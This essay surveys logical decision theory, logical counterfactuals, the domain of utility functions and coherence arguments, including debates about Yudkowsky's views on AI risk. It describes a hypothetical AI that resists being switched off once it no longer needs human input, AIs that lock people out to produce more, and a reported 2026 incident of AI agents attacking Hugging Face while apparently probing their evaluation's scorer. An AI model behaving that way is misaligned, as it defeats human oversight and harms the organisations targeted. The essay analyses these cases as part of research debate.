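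One commenter therefore suggests that agents update on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It does badly when a digit of pi serves as the coin, but the commenter doubts that such cases are common. An agent that expected one could also commit itself in advance.

The claim that an agent's choice settles which world is real has the least support here. In the original mugging, the world where the coin lands heads is at least possible. But if the digit is even, no consistent world exists in which it is odd, so the agent's choice has no such world to affect.

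### Supposing that one is a different agent

The claim is much more secure when an agent faces an exact copy of herself. If two deterministic players run the same program on the same input in a prisoner's dilemma, they do the same thing. The program's output determines whether the actual world contains two cooperators or two defectors, and we can say this without describing anything impossible. The agent has to consider an impossible world only when she compares the output her program will return with the one it won't.

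Schwarz would avoid the impossible world even here by having her suppose that she is a different kind of agent, which she could have been. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) describes what a deterministic agent can do in similar terms. Someone who has fallen out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she wants, whereas a hiker at a junction turns left or right depending on her beliefs and desires. A decision is available to the hiker if some possible change in her beliefs and desires would lead to it. No mathematical fact has to change, because a hiker with different desires gives her decision procedure a different input.

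Schwarz also argues that supposing a mathematical falsehood makes probabilities incoherent. The agent presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic while she supposes that her function returns a different output. But basic arithmetic implies that it does not return that output, and coherent probabilities assign probability 1 to whatever follows from a certainty. He therefore doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares can adapt Joyce's theorem to FDT, as they claim, because the theorem requires coherent probabilities. It is also unclear what else to hold fixed, such as FDT's output in other problems, when we suppose that it gives a different output in one problem. If its outputs in other problems change too, FDT may recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

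Yudkowsky and Soares object that CDT also has to imagine impossible situations, because it changes the agent's physical act while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies this, saying that when we ask what would happen if someone took one box, we imagine that her decision function returns "one box" as well. A forum commenter answered that Schwarz's side also relies on an unclear notion, because David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals has us look at the closest possible world in which the agent acts differently, and there may be no fact about which world is closest. This vagueness is a real problem, but a less serious one than having to suppose something contradictory.

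Schwarz's proposal leaves the agent with the difficulty of deciding what else would be different if she were another kind of agent. If she imagines herself as a cooperator but her twin as still a defector, she gets CDT's answer. If she holds fixed that the twin is an exact copy, both become cooperators and she gets FDT's answer. His objection therefore changes how we describe the comparison, but doesn't refute the claim that one program determines what both players do.

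### Which algorithm a physical process runs

MacAskill uses the example of a foreign calculator with reversed minus signs to argue that no fact settles which function a machine computes. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he adds that most theories of physical computation make the problem worse. Under these theories, physical states are matched to steps in a computation, and because many matchings are possible, one process can run many algorithms at once.

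A forum commenter replied with a case in which an agent sits in a red room and its twin sits in a blue one. The agent's program is written in C, and the twin's is a translation of it into an invented language that swaps capital and small letters. The agent supposes that its program returns "cooperate" in the red room. The program treats the two colours alike, so it would also return "cooperate" in the blue room. Translation never changes what the program does, so the agent can infer that the twin cooperates too, without settling whether the two programs are "really" the same algorithm.

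Soares and Fallenstein make the same inference the basis of their proof-based theory. Any proof about an outcome has to include the effects of the agent's copies, wherever they are, so the agent has no separate step for finding them. This is a good answer to MacAskill if the agent has an accurate description of the world and a way of avoiding spurious proofs. It also suggests why a far-fetched match between the agent's program and the US economy need not matter. Constructing the match would probably require knowing what the economy was going to do, so the match would not help the agent predict anything.

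MacAskill also objects that FDT draws a sharp line with no physical basis. Suppose some condition makes people take one box and also, by a separate route, puts money in the opaque box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. If the condition gradually becomes more complicated, until it resembles a predictor who works out what people will do, then at some point a tiny physical change must switch the recommendation to one box. EDT's recommendation also switches suddenly, when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. But we can measure accuracy, and FDT has no agreed measure of how far a process depends on the agent's algorithm.

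This objection has little force in the case of an exact copy, because the two machines would do the same thing even if someone interpreted their outputs by different conventions. It has more force when a predictor works differently from the agent.

### Similar but not identical agents

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* asks what would happen to a similar agent's output if one's own were different. An agent's brother may think much as she does, but his decision procedure is a different function. The essay argues that there is no answer to whether his output would change if her function returned something it cannot return, and that FDT gives no guidance unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

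If the answer depended on how strongly the outputs are correlated, FDT would lose what separates it from EDT. Suppose a gene makes people likely to take both boxes, and the predictor checks only for the gene. An agent who learns that her algorithm returns "one box" becomes more confident that she lacks the gene and will be rich, so the correlation favours taking one box. But FDT is supposed to recommend taking both, as it does when the predictor looks only at nationality.

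The essay also considers counting only correlations with other algorithms. This fails if an algorithm checks people for a lesion and, when it finds one, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. Refusing to smoke is then evidence that the algorithm did no damage, though refusing has no effect on what the algorithm did. FDT therefore needs a measure that reflects something other than how often two algorithms agree, and the author sees no plausible candidate.

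The essay goes too far in saying that only an exact simulation is enough. Soares and Fallenstein discuss an opponent in a prisoner's dilemma who does whatever the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. The opponent's program uses the agent's output as one of its steps, so we know how a different output would affect the opponent, even though it is not a copy of the agent.

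Some programs can cooperate even when neither contains the other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Suppose two FairBots meet, and let P be "both cooperate". If P is provable, each finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate and P is true. By Löb's theorem, it follows that P is provable. The same theorem led to the agent's mistake in the five-and-ten problem, but here it leads to a good result for both players. Another program, PrudentBot, also cooperates with FairBot but defects against a program that cooperates with everyone.

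However, these programs can read each other's code, and the links between them can be proved from it. There may be no such proof for two brothers, or for two AI systems that only had similar training. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent fully controls its exact copies and that its control over others falls quickly as they become less similar to it, but they leave open how this would work. In most realistic cases, including many in which someone predicts the agent fairly well, the similarity objection therefore weakens the claim that a choice settles which world is real.

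One of the essay's arguments concerns identical agents. Suppose an agent's counterpart has been psychologically identical to her until now, and defects against her. It seems she should defect too, but then the two are running the same algorithm, so FDT tells her to cooperate. If she cooperates, they are running different algorithms, so she should defect. This is puzzling if the two can still diverge. If they are exact deterministic copies with the same input, the other player's defection already implies hers, so she cannot hold that defection fixed while she considers cooperating.

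### Utilities for impossible mathematics

Even if we could say what an impossible world would be like, it might not make sense to give it a utility. In a forum discussion of whether utilities can be infinite, one commenter suggested that there may be a number for how good the whole mathematical multiverse is, but no function, because a function would also have to assign numbers to other, counterfactual mathematical multiverses. The commenter considered those even more dubious than the actual one, whose existence is already in doubt.

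In terms of type signatures, the worry is that the domain has only one member. If m is the whole of mathematics as it actually is, then

U : {m} → ℝ

gives out a single number and ranks nothing, so it can't guide a choice. The commenter offered this as one guess among several, and still thought utility functions useful for small everyday choices, such as whether to go to the shop for milk.

An agent who faces an exact copy of herself can avoid the problem by assigning utilities to "we both cooperate" and "we both defect". Each describes a possible pair of acts as long as she leaves out the details of the program that produces them. She can't leave them out in Dai's original scheme, because it assigns utilities to execution histories. When a program calls her own algorithm, all but one of the histories she considers for that program are mathematically impossible.

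## Does logical decision theory fix what preferences are about?

If an agent's program determines what an exact copy of her does, her choice can determine facts outside her own future. Some writers infer that her preferences must be about whole worlds. The clearest statements of this inference and the reply to it are in two discussions between Steven Byrnes and his readers.

### The exchange with Byrnes

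In *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025), Byrnes argues that a superintelligent AI could have preferences about other things besides future states. He thought Yudkowsky expected such an AI to behave like a pure consequentialist, at least as a strong default. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky means something different by "consequentialism". The commenter said Yudkowsky thinks smart AIs will maximize a utility function over "computations/universe-trajectories", and that Byrnes would understand this better if he studied logical decision theory.

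Byrnes answered that Yudkowsky's own case for taking one box in Newcomb's problem starts from a preference about the future, which is to end up with more money. An agent uses a good decision theory to fulfil its desires, and the theory works the same way whether or not those desires are entirely about the future. He concluded that decision theory "is unrelated to our conversation here".

The commenter replied that the point of studying LDT was to see that the preferences Yudkowsky has in mind have a different type signature from the ones Byrnes was imagining. The commenter said that an agent can have preferences about the past that its decision still influences, as in Parfit's hitchhiker. On this view, decisions influence "which worlds end up real vs counterfactual" rather than causing future states, so preferences are over worlds.

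Byrnes had a similar discussion with Simon Skade, the critic who brought up the agent that wants diamonds and then paperclips, under *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. Skade explained that a "world" was a way the whole universe might unfold, which could be written as a program that includes the agent. The agent imagines the world that goes with each output of its decision function and chooses the output whose world it most prefers. Skade was not sure that anyone had fully formalized this.

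Byrnes told Skade that he hadn't meant "consequentialist" to imply CDT. He used the word to describe an agent's final preferences, whereas a decision theory is about how to act on them. He added that a preference about future states can concern many dates. Skade replied that if Byrnes meant this, the two ideas were close enough to treat as equivalent, although LDT made some difference.

### Meanings of "consequentialism"

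Part of the disagreement is about what "consequentialism" means. The commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* thought Yudkowsky used the word for the general fact that solving a new problem usually takes some kind of search for actions that bring about a result. A program that searches railway timetables for the most scenic route to Edinburgh is consequentialist in this sense but not in Byrnes's, because the scenery is part of the journey and makes no difference to the state of the world afterwards.

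The commenter suggested that Byrnes call his own notion "farfuturepumping" instead. Byrnes said he would consider it only if someone convinced him that the existing word was misleading.

LDT suggests another meaning of "consequence". The commenter described the consequence of an output as the way the universe looks given that output, so a consequence need not come after the output. In Newcomb's problem, the million dollars in the opaque box is a consequence of the output "one box" in this sense, even though the predictor put it there before the agent chose.

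Another reader of the post called a preference consequentialist if the agent chooses its actions mainly by their consequences. That would include the preference that people stay in control throughout, which Byrnes does not count as consequentialist. The reader thought Byrnes's strict notion was a good approximation in some circumstances, such as when value adds up over time, so the future matters much more than the present.

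These meanings are easy to confuse. An AI that solves difficult new problems probably has to search for actions that work, but it may be searching for a plan that leaves people in control at every step. Logical decision theory specifies which facts an agent should treat as depending on its choice. The agent could treat the contents of a box, a prediction and a copy's behaviour as depending on its choice, but care about only one of them.

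### What Yudkowsky's texts assume

Byrnes's main evidence about Yudkowsky is the essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which argues that an agent whose choices fit no consistent utility function will sometimes defeat its own aims. In one example, a diner keeps paying a cent to swap his pizza for another, and the swaps lead back to the pizza he started with. Byrnes points out that this defeats the diner's aims only if they are about which pizza he ends up eating.

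Byrnes then argues that Yudkowsky either tacitly assumes that utility is about something like the future state of the world, or is wrong to suggest that people could see an AI defeating its own aims. If utility can depend on anything, some utility function fits whatever the AI does.

A reader of *Foom & Doom 2* reread Yudkowsky's essay and found that he usually makes the goal clear in each example. One concerns a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible and values every life equally. Elsewhere, he accepts that someone may prefer particular apples to others. His argument applies once she has said what she prefers and then makes trades that leave her with less of it.

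The reader's best evidence comes from the essay's discussion of the Allais paradox, a pattern in which people give up more for certainty than any utility function over prizes allows. Someone might defend these choices by saying she values the comfort of feeling certain. Yudkowsky says it is not "mathematically improper" to value emotions we feel while deciding. He objects that these feelings may matter much less than the decision itself if millions of dollars or human lives depend on it. A feeling during a decision is over before the outcome arrives, so a preference for it is clearly not about future states.

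This passage shows that Yudkowsky does not think all coherent preferences are about the future. It is still compatible with Byrnes's claim, which was only that Yudkowsky treats preferences about the future as a strong default for superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky allows the preference for a comfortable feeling but expects more important concerns to outweigh it.

Byrnes also cites Yudkowsky's "Problem of fully updated deference", a reply to the proposal that an AI should try to satisfy people's preferences while remaining unsure what they are, so that it has a reason to accept correction. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI has a reason to listen to people only until it knows the colour. After that, it has nothing more to learn from them and no reason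 to let them switch it off.

This AI does seem to care only about what the universe ends up containing. But suppose it instead wanted as many such paperclips as possible to exist in every year from now on, including the years when it was still carrying out its plan. That would not be a pure preference about future states in Byrnes's sense, and the AI would still have a reason to resist being switched off. The argument requires only that the AI give little or no weight to people's ability to switch it off in the meantime, so we can't infer from it which domain Yudkowsky had in mind.

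The same is true of his outcome pump, an imaginary device from the essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). The pump resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far from its centre. The building explodes and throws her body far away, which satisfies the request. The request specifies only where she ends up, so it leaves out how she gets there. But the pump works by rejecting whole histories, so its owner could have asked for a history in which she walks out unharmed.

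Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky would answer correctly if asked directly about the domain of a utility function. He guesses, with low confidence, that Yudkowsky has not applied the point to the rest of his thinking about AI risk. After the objections, Byrnes added a note to his post acknowledging that he might have misread Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky's general statements about utility don't specify what utilities are assigned to, and the corrigibility paper he co-wrote assigned them to complete histories. But his best-known examples are mostly about what an agent ends up with, so a reader who learned the theory from them could easily come away with Byrnes's impression. None of these texts uses LDT to derive what utilities must be assigned to, so even establishing Yudkowsky's view would not show that LDT requires it.

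### The argument from LDT to worlds

Neither Skade nor the commenter on the later post set out the inference as a formal argument, but it seems to need these steps:

1. An ideal agent follows LDT.
2. An agent who follows LDT compares whole worlds.
3. An agent's preferences must range over the things it compares.
4. Therefore, an ideal agent's preferences range over whole worlds.

Many philosophers would reject the claim that an ideal agent follows LDT, since they think taking one box in Newcomb's problem is irrational. The problem of logical counterfactuals gives them another reason to doubt it. But even if we grant the claim, the conclusion does not follow in the sense that matters for AI.

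The claim that LDT agents compare whole worlds fits Dai's UDT, which assigns utilities to complete execution histories, but it fits some other versions of LDT less well. In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent's graph needs only a few variables, such as the prediction and her payoff. Demski's agents assign utilities to events and never need to consider a complete world.

It seems fair to reply that these are just convenient ways of describing large sets of worlds, but the same reply applies equally to CDT. On one standard account, a CDT agent also imagines a whole world for each act, including everything that happened before the act. So if comparing worlds determined what preferences are about, CDT would determine it too, and studying LDT would not reveal a new type signature.

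The theories do differ in which worlds the agent compares. A CDT agent compares worlds that share a past up to the moment she acts, while an LDT agent may compare worlds with different pasts, because a predictor may have forecast a different output or a copy may have acted differently.

The remaining step, that preferences must range over the things an agent compares, is ambiguous. It might mean that the utility function takes whole world histories as its input. This doesn't rule out preferences about end states, because any utility function over end states can be rewritten as one over histories, so Byrnes's purely future-oriented AI would still qualify. Or it might mean that the agent's utility must depend on more than the end state. That would exclude Byrnes's AI, but it isn't true in general. For example, a shopper can compare two cars and care only about their prices. Similarly, the outcome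 pump selects whole histories, but whether a history satisfies the request in the example depends only on where the mother ends up.

An LDT agent can do the same. Let h be a history and s_T(h) its last state. An agent who cares only about end states can score each possible output a of her decision function F by

score(a) = Σ P(h | do(F = a)) × u(s_T(h))

The sum runs over all histories, including ones with different pasts, but the utility function u still depends only on the last state of each. This agent follows LDT and has a pure preference about the end state.

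LDT specifies how an agent should choose given her utility function, and it does not rule out utility functions that seem arbitrary. So even if it is arbitrary for an agent to care only about the future when her choice also settles facts about the past, as a defender of the argument might say, LDT does not forbid it. Whether such preferences are reasonable is a separate question, which philosophers debated before anyone proposed LDT. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines waking up in hospital without remembering whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. He would rather have had the ten hours, although that means more pain in his life as a whole. One can think this preference irrational without holding any view about Newcomb's problem.

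### Four agents in Newcomb's problem

Suppose four agents each face Newcomb's problem at noon and then take the train home. The inland train costs $20 and the coastal train costs $40. Two of the agents care only about how much money they have at midnight. The other two also care about the view from the coastal train and would pay up to $50 to see it.

| | Cares only about money at midnight | Also cares about the view |
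|---|---|---|
| **Follows CDT** | Takes both boxes and the inland train | Takes both boxes and the coastal train |
| **Follows LDT** | Takes one box and the inland train | Takes one box and the coastal train |

Each agent's decision theory determines how many boxes she takes, and her preferences determine which train she takes. The agent in the bottom left cell is the one Byrnes described to the commenter. She takes one box because she wants more money later, and she has no preferences about the past or about what happens on the way home.

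We can see the same separation in the general formula

EU(a) = Σ P(h if a) × U(h)

Replacing CDT with LDT changes the probabilities, while giving the agent a preference for the coastal view changes U. Any combination of decision theory and U gives the agent complete instructions, at least where LDT's logical counterfactuals make sense.

Some versions of LDT can still restrict preferences, as Kosoy's monotonicity principle did. But that principle is a further assumption, and an agent who doesn't accept it can still decide as though she determines her algorithm's output.

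Updatelessness creates a problem for indexical preferences. Suppose a program learns that someone is about to make two copies of it and give each a number. Copy 1 can then take $10 for itself, at a cost of $50 to copy 2. Each copy cares only about its own money. If copy 1 learns its number and updates on it, it will take the $10.

An updateless agent instead evaluates the policy from the point before the copying, when it is equally likely to become either copy. Taking the money is then worth

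0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × (−$50) = −$20

so the agent adopts a policy of leaving it. When copy 1 learns its number, it follows this policy and gives up the $10. It behaves as if it cared equally about both copies, though its preference was only ever for its own money.

Dai raised a related difficulty in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), noting that the type signature of UDT's utility function implicitly assumes that the agent has no indexical values, whereas people seem to have them. This is the best argument that a decision theory constrains what preferences are about. It does not help the argument against Byrnes, though, because it concerns whose welfare an agent counts. An updateless agent could care about all its copies equally and still care only about how much money they have in the end.

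### Parfit's hitchhiker and the past

The commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* used Parfit's hitchhiker to show that preferences can be about the past. When an LDT agent pays the driver after reaching the city, she seems to be acting on a preference about something that has already happened, the lift he gave her.

But she could pay without any such wish, even if she cares only about being alive next week and having as much money as possible. When she compares "pay" with "keep the money", she considers how next week could turn out, and "pay" makes it far more likely that she is alive. The lift matters to her only as a means to that future. An agent who cared only about end states would therefore pay if she followed LDT.

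A preference about the past would not by itself make her pay either. Suppose she follows CDT but cares deeply that the driver was kind to her, apart from any benefit to herself. Once she is in the city, paying cannot affect how he treated her, so she keeps the money.

It seems better to say that the hitchhiker follows a policy she evaluates from an earlier standpoint, before the driver predicts whether she will pay. From that standpoint, being someone who pays leads to the better future. An updateless agent keeps using that standpoint when she arrives in the city, so we can explain why she pays without attributing to her any preference about the past.

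The commenter might answer that the example was only meant to show that such preferences are possible. They are, but we need a different case to show how one could affect a choice. Suppose that last year the driver found the agent's brother in the desert. He would take the brother to the city only if he predicted that the agent would pay him $1,000 today on hearing of the rescue. The driver's predictions are right 99% of the time. He took the brother to the city, and the brother enjoyed another year of life, then died of an unrelated illness. That extra year makes no difference to anything that happens from now on. The driver now tells the agent what he did and asks for the money.

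Let V be the amount that the extra year is worth to her. If her decision function's output is "pay", the driver probably rescued her brother, and she pays $1,000 if he did. The expected value is

0.99 × (V − $1,000)

If the output is "refuse", he rescued her brother only by mistake, and the expected value is

0.01 × V

An agent who follows LDT without updating on the rescue pays if V is more than about $1,010. If she cares only about the future, V is 0 and she refuses. A CDT agent refuses however large V is, because paying now cannot affect whether her brother had that year. In this case, unlike the original one, an LDT agent's choice depends on whether she cares about the past for its own sake.

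### Preferences that CDT leaves idle

So a weaker version of the commenter's claim holds. If an agent cares about the past, or about distant places that she cannot affect causally, LDT can let that concern guide her choices in cases where CDT would not. But LDT does not require her to care about them.

In *Can you control the past?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. Someone makes a perfect copy of it, moves the copy far away and gives both the same inputs. Each can either send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself. CDT recommends taking the $1,000, which leaves both worse off, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith thinks that taking the $1,000 would be crazy.

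Carlsmith also gives the agent and its copy a whiteboard each. If the agent wants certain words to appear on its copy's board, it can write them on its own board. The copy's board will have the same words, even though no signal has passed between them. He argues that agents can have this kind of control over past events too.

The agent in the money case is selfish, so that case doesn't test what happens when an agent cares about its copy. Suppose a loud noise is playing in both rooms. Each agent can press a button that costs it $10 and stops the noise in its own room. Neither minds the noise in its own room, but each values the other's relief at $100.

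Let p be the probability that the copy presses its button. A CDT agent treats p as independent of its own choice, and gets these values:

- **Press:** 100p − 10
- **Don't press:** 100p

It doesn't press, and it would make the same choice if it valued the other's relief at a million dollars. An LDT agent sees that both will press or neither will, so pressing is worth 100 − 10 = 90, not pressing is worth 0, and it presses. Both calculations would be the same if one agent ran a century before the other, as long as their inputs were identical.

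The reason is easiest to see when utility divides into two parts:

U(h) = v(what the act can affect causally) + w(everything else)

Under CDT, the expected value of w is the same for every act, so it cancels out when the agent compares them. Under LDT, the expected value of w can differ between outputs, because a copy or a predictor may have depended on the same decision function.

Some preferences that involve the past don't divide up in this way. Someone who wants to keep her promises cares about how her present acts fit with her earlier ones. If she promised on Monday to lend her neighbour a ladder, that promise can give her a reason under CDT to lend it on Friday, because she can still cause the promise to be kept or broken. Only a concern for the past on its own has no effect on what CDT recommends.

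EDT lets preferences about the past guide choices in more cases than LDT does. In XOR blackmail, a homeowner who follows EDT pays because paying is evidence that her house has no termites, even though the termites do not depend on her decision procedure. An LDT agent does not pay, because she cannot affect whether there are termites, either causally or logically. She also cannot affect most of history, since nobody in ancient Rome, for example, was predicting her choices or running a copy of her program. When another agent is merely similar to her, it is unclear how much of its behaviour she should treat as depending on her own.

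This gives the designer of an AI an extra detail to specify. Suppose the designer wants the AI to make paperclips and must decide whether its utility function counts the ones that already exist. Under CDT, counting them doesn't affect the AI's choices, because it adds the same number to every option. Under LDT, it can. Suppose a factory owner would have made extra paperclips only if they predicted that the AI would later pay for them. An AI that counts all paperclips might pay, while one that counts only future paperclips would keep its money to make more.

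## What an agent's choices reveal about its preferences

If decision theory doesn't settle what an agent's preferences are about, we might hope to find out by watching what the agent does. Some well-known arguments about advanced AI start from behaviour. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a reference page, describes a family of results showing that an agent incurs some penalty unless its beliefs or behaviour look consistent in some respect.

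### The money pump

The simplest penalty is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time and that leaves it where it started but with less money. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. A waiter is about to serve him a slice of mushroom pizza.

1. The diner pays one cent to have pineapple instead.
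2. The waiter offers onion at no charge, and he accepts.
3. The waiter offers mushroom at no charge, and he accepts.

He now has the slice he started with and one cent less. In Byrnes's retelling he pays a cent for every swap, so he loses money for as long as the offers continue. No utility function over toppings fits his choices, because it would have to rank onion above pineapple, pineapple above mushroom, and mushroom above onion. He would not have paid to go in a circle if he had held any of the six consistent rankings without ties, and the argument doesn't favour any one of them.

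Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy does strictly better. Another of his examples involves no circular preferences. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have done better not to trade, no matter how she values oranges relative to apples.

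Both examples need an assumption about what the agent wants. Alice has to want more apples, and Yudkowsky says in a footnote that the diner has to want more money, or at least have a use for the time he wasted.

### The customer who likes to see the waiter run

Byrnes asks what follows if the customer doesn't care about pizza but enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. Suppose each trip is worth five cents to him, and he pays one cent for each of three swaps.

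| | Pizza at the end | Trips | Payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cares about the pizza and money he ends up with** | No change | 0 | −3 cents | −3 cents |
| **Cares about the waiter's trips and money** | 0 | +15 cents | −3 cents | +12 cents |

An onlooker sees the same events whether the customer's utility function covers only how the evening ends or also what happens during it. The customer's choices are self-defeating in the first case and a bargain in the second.

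We could test further by telling the customer in advance that the swaps will bring him back to mushroom, or by bringing the pizzas on a trolley so that nobody has to run. If he then stops swapping, we learn something about why he was swapping. But each test assumes that we know what else he might care about. He may simply enjoy annoying waiters, for example, and he could still do that when they use a trolley.

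This difficulty arises in any attempt to show that someone has circular preferences. The pineapple slice a diner turns down at 7:00 and the one he accepts at 7:05 count as the same option only if he doesn't care about the time or what else was on offer. One suggestion from philosophy is to ask people whether they were drawing such distinctions. That seems reasonable for diners, but we may not be able to assume that an AI would answer honestly.

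### A utility function for any behaviour

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used a general construction to show how far this goes. Take any policy π, however pointless, and define a utility function over histories that include the agent's actions:

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π prescribes, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

No policy can have an expected utility above 1. An agent that follows π gets 1 whatever the world does, so π is optimal.

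A robot that twitches its arm at every step and does nothing else counts as a perfect maximizer of expected utility, although it hardly seems to want anything. If someone offers it $1,000 to keep still, it twitches, and the resulting history has a utility of 1. If someone offers it a series of bad trades, it twitches again, so nobody can pump money out of it.

Shah's own version gives a point for each step at which the action matches the policy. A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper with a similar construction pointed out that this can reward departing from the policy. Suppose that following the policy ends the run after two steps, while departing from it once, at the second step, extends the run to ten. Following the policy then earns 2 points, and departing from it earns 9. Giving the whole history 1 if every action matches the policy and 0 otherwise removes the problem.

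If a utility function's domain is all histories, calling an agent a utility maximizer rules out no behaviour. The forum discussion *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments and this* accepts this and suggests that reasoning about policies directly may be a better way to predict behaviour. But it says utility functions can also be used to write down what we ourselves want, and a wide domain is an advantage there.

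The claim rules out more behavior when we restrict what utility can depend on. Suppose the diner's utility depends only on which pizza and how much money he ends up with, and he knows every offer in advance. Trading in a circle still fits a utility function of this kind if he prefers less money. But if he also goes out of his way to pick up a cent from the floor, no such function explains both choices, unless he is indifferent to cents.

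The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to any set of outcomes, whether end states or histories, so it doesn't supply the restriction. If an agent knows exactly what each act will lead to, the theorem requires little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes.

### Attempts to narrow the domain

The robot's twitching can also be optimal if preferences range over worlds, as Skade proposes. This domain may look narrower than Shah's, since a world has to unfold according to some program, and many sequences of states and actions are therefore not worlds. But whatever the robot does is a physical event in some world, so we can assign utility 1 to the worlds in which it always twitches and 0 to the others. Even if an ideal agent's preferences do range over worlds, we can't infer anything about its behavior from that alone.

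A better reply appeals to simplicity. For most policies, Shah's utility function is just the policy written out again, with a 1 beside each prescribed action. A commenter pointed out that a policy with no pattern would need a table larger than the physical universe, so nobody will build an AI that follows one. Shah expects an AI that contains an explicit utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because such a function would have to be fairly simple. But some aimless agents are also simple and easy to build, such as a random number generator connected to a motor.

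*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay sceptical of common arguments about AI risk, sets out a version of the argument based on training. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, and "achieve X" seems simpler than "achieve X, but only until Friday" or "achieve X without doing Y". Training should therefore favour goals about outcomes over constraints. The essay doubts that training will by default produce AIs that plan for such outcomes. Even if it does, the argument doesn't single out end states, because "people are in control at every step" is hardly more complicated than "people are in control at the end". Skade, however, objects that Byrnes has not specified how an AI would weigh a preference for human control at every step against its other aims. Skade thinks the full utility function might be complex, in which case training would be unlikely to produce it.

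Another commenter thought Shah had missed how the money-pump argument works in practice. The commenter argued that developers train AIs in environments that grade later results, where a strategy that wastes energy going in circles gets a low grade. Training would therefore remove a preference for endless circular trades. As an example, the commenter cited the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked.

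A reply in the same discussion accepted the argument from training but pointed out that it adds a premise. The argument gives a reason to think that outcomes matter to the AI, which coherence alone does not. The attack is good evidence that AI agents can pursue a result through many steps, but weak evidence about whether a differently trained agent could also care how it gets the result.

One of Byrnes's critics would start from the fact that people build an AI to do certain tasks despite a wide range of obstacles, which tells us roughly what it aims at before we consider coherence. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* gives an example of this kind of inference. A rat has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it for food. Experimenters then start the rat six steps from the lever. If the rat walks six steps and presses it, the hypothesis that the rat is trying to press the lever predicted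 this correctly, and the hypothesis that it walks three steps and lowers its paw did not.

This restores much of the content that Shah's construction removes, since a robot that just twitches is rarely useful. But it doesn't separate an AI that values human control at every step from one that values it only at the end. In the earlier example, an AI can choose between plan A, which leaves people in control throughout, and plan B, which locks them out for a while and produces more. The two kinds of AI will behave identically on any task where a lockout is impossible or pointless. Most ordinary tasks are like that, so we can't infer from good performance on them which kind we have.

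Coherence arguments might still help predict how an agent changes. Grace (2021) disagrees with Shah, arguing in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that they imply a pressure toward such behavior. For example, an AI with some goals and some aimless habits could notice that the habits get in the way and remove them. Shah thought a conclusion like this was plausible but needed further assumptions about the rest of the AI. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* also calls Shah's argument technically sound but argues that it leaves out a connection between coherence and goals. Any such pressure would start from whatever the agent already cares about, so it would give Byrnes's customer no reason to stop sending the waiter to the kitchen.

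### Thornley's challenge to the theorems

Shah accepted that coherent agents maximize expected utility but denied that this tells us much. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes an earlier step in the argument. Writers on AI safety had often cited theorems to show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Thornley argues that none of the theorems they cite proves this claim.

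Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links their four axioms to maximizing expected utility, but it doesn't show that an agent who violates an axiom will pursue a dominated strategy. That requires a separate argument that the agent will accept a bad series of trades, and Thornley thinks this argument fails for the completeness axiom.

Suppose that Maria has job offers in Leeds and Lisbon and prefers neither. This isn't a tie, because an extra £500 a year in Leeds wouldn't decide the matter for her. She can't compare the two, so her preferences are incomplete. Someone might try to exploit her as follows:

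1. Maria holds the Leeds offer and swaps it for Lisbon, which she doesn't think worse.
2. She swaps Lisbon for the Leeds job at £500 a year less, which she doesn't think worse than Lisbon.

She would end up with a worse version of the job she started with. But she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already given up, so she refuses the second swap and keeps Lisbon. Her preferences are still incomplete, and she hasn't followed a dominated strategy.

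Agents who have a range of probabilities for an event, instead of a single number, can also avoid sure losses if they use a suitable rule for choosing plans, according to a post that Jesse Clifton co-wrote. An observer may later find one set of probabilities that would justify everything the agents did, but the agents might not endorse those probabilities.

Critics gave two main answers, the first of which was about the term "coherence theorem". One critic compared *There are no coherence theorems* to a denial that there are impossibility theorems about voting. Thornley replied that people may call whatever they like a coherence theorem, but that the claim about dominated strategies is still false.

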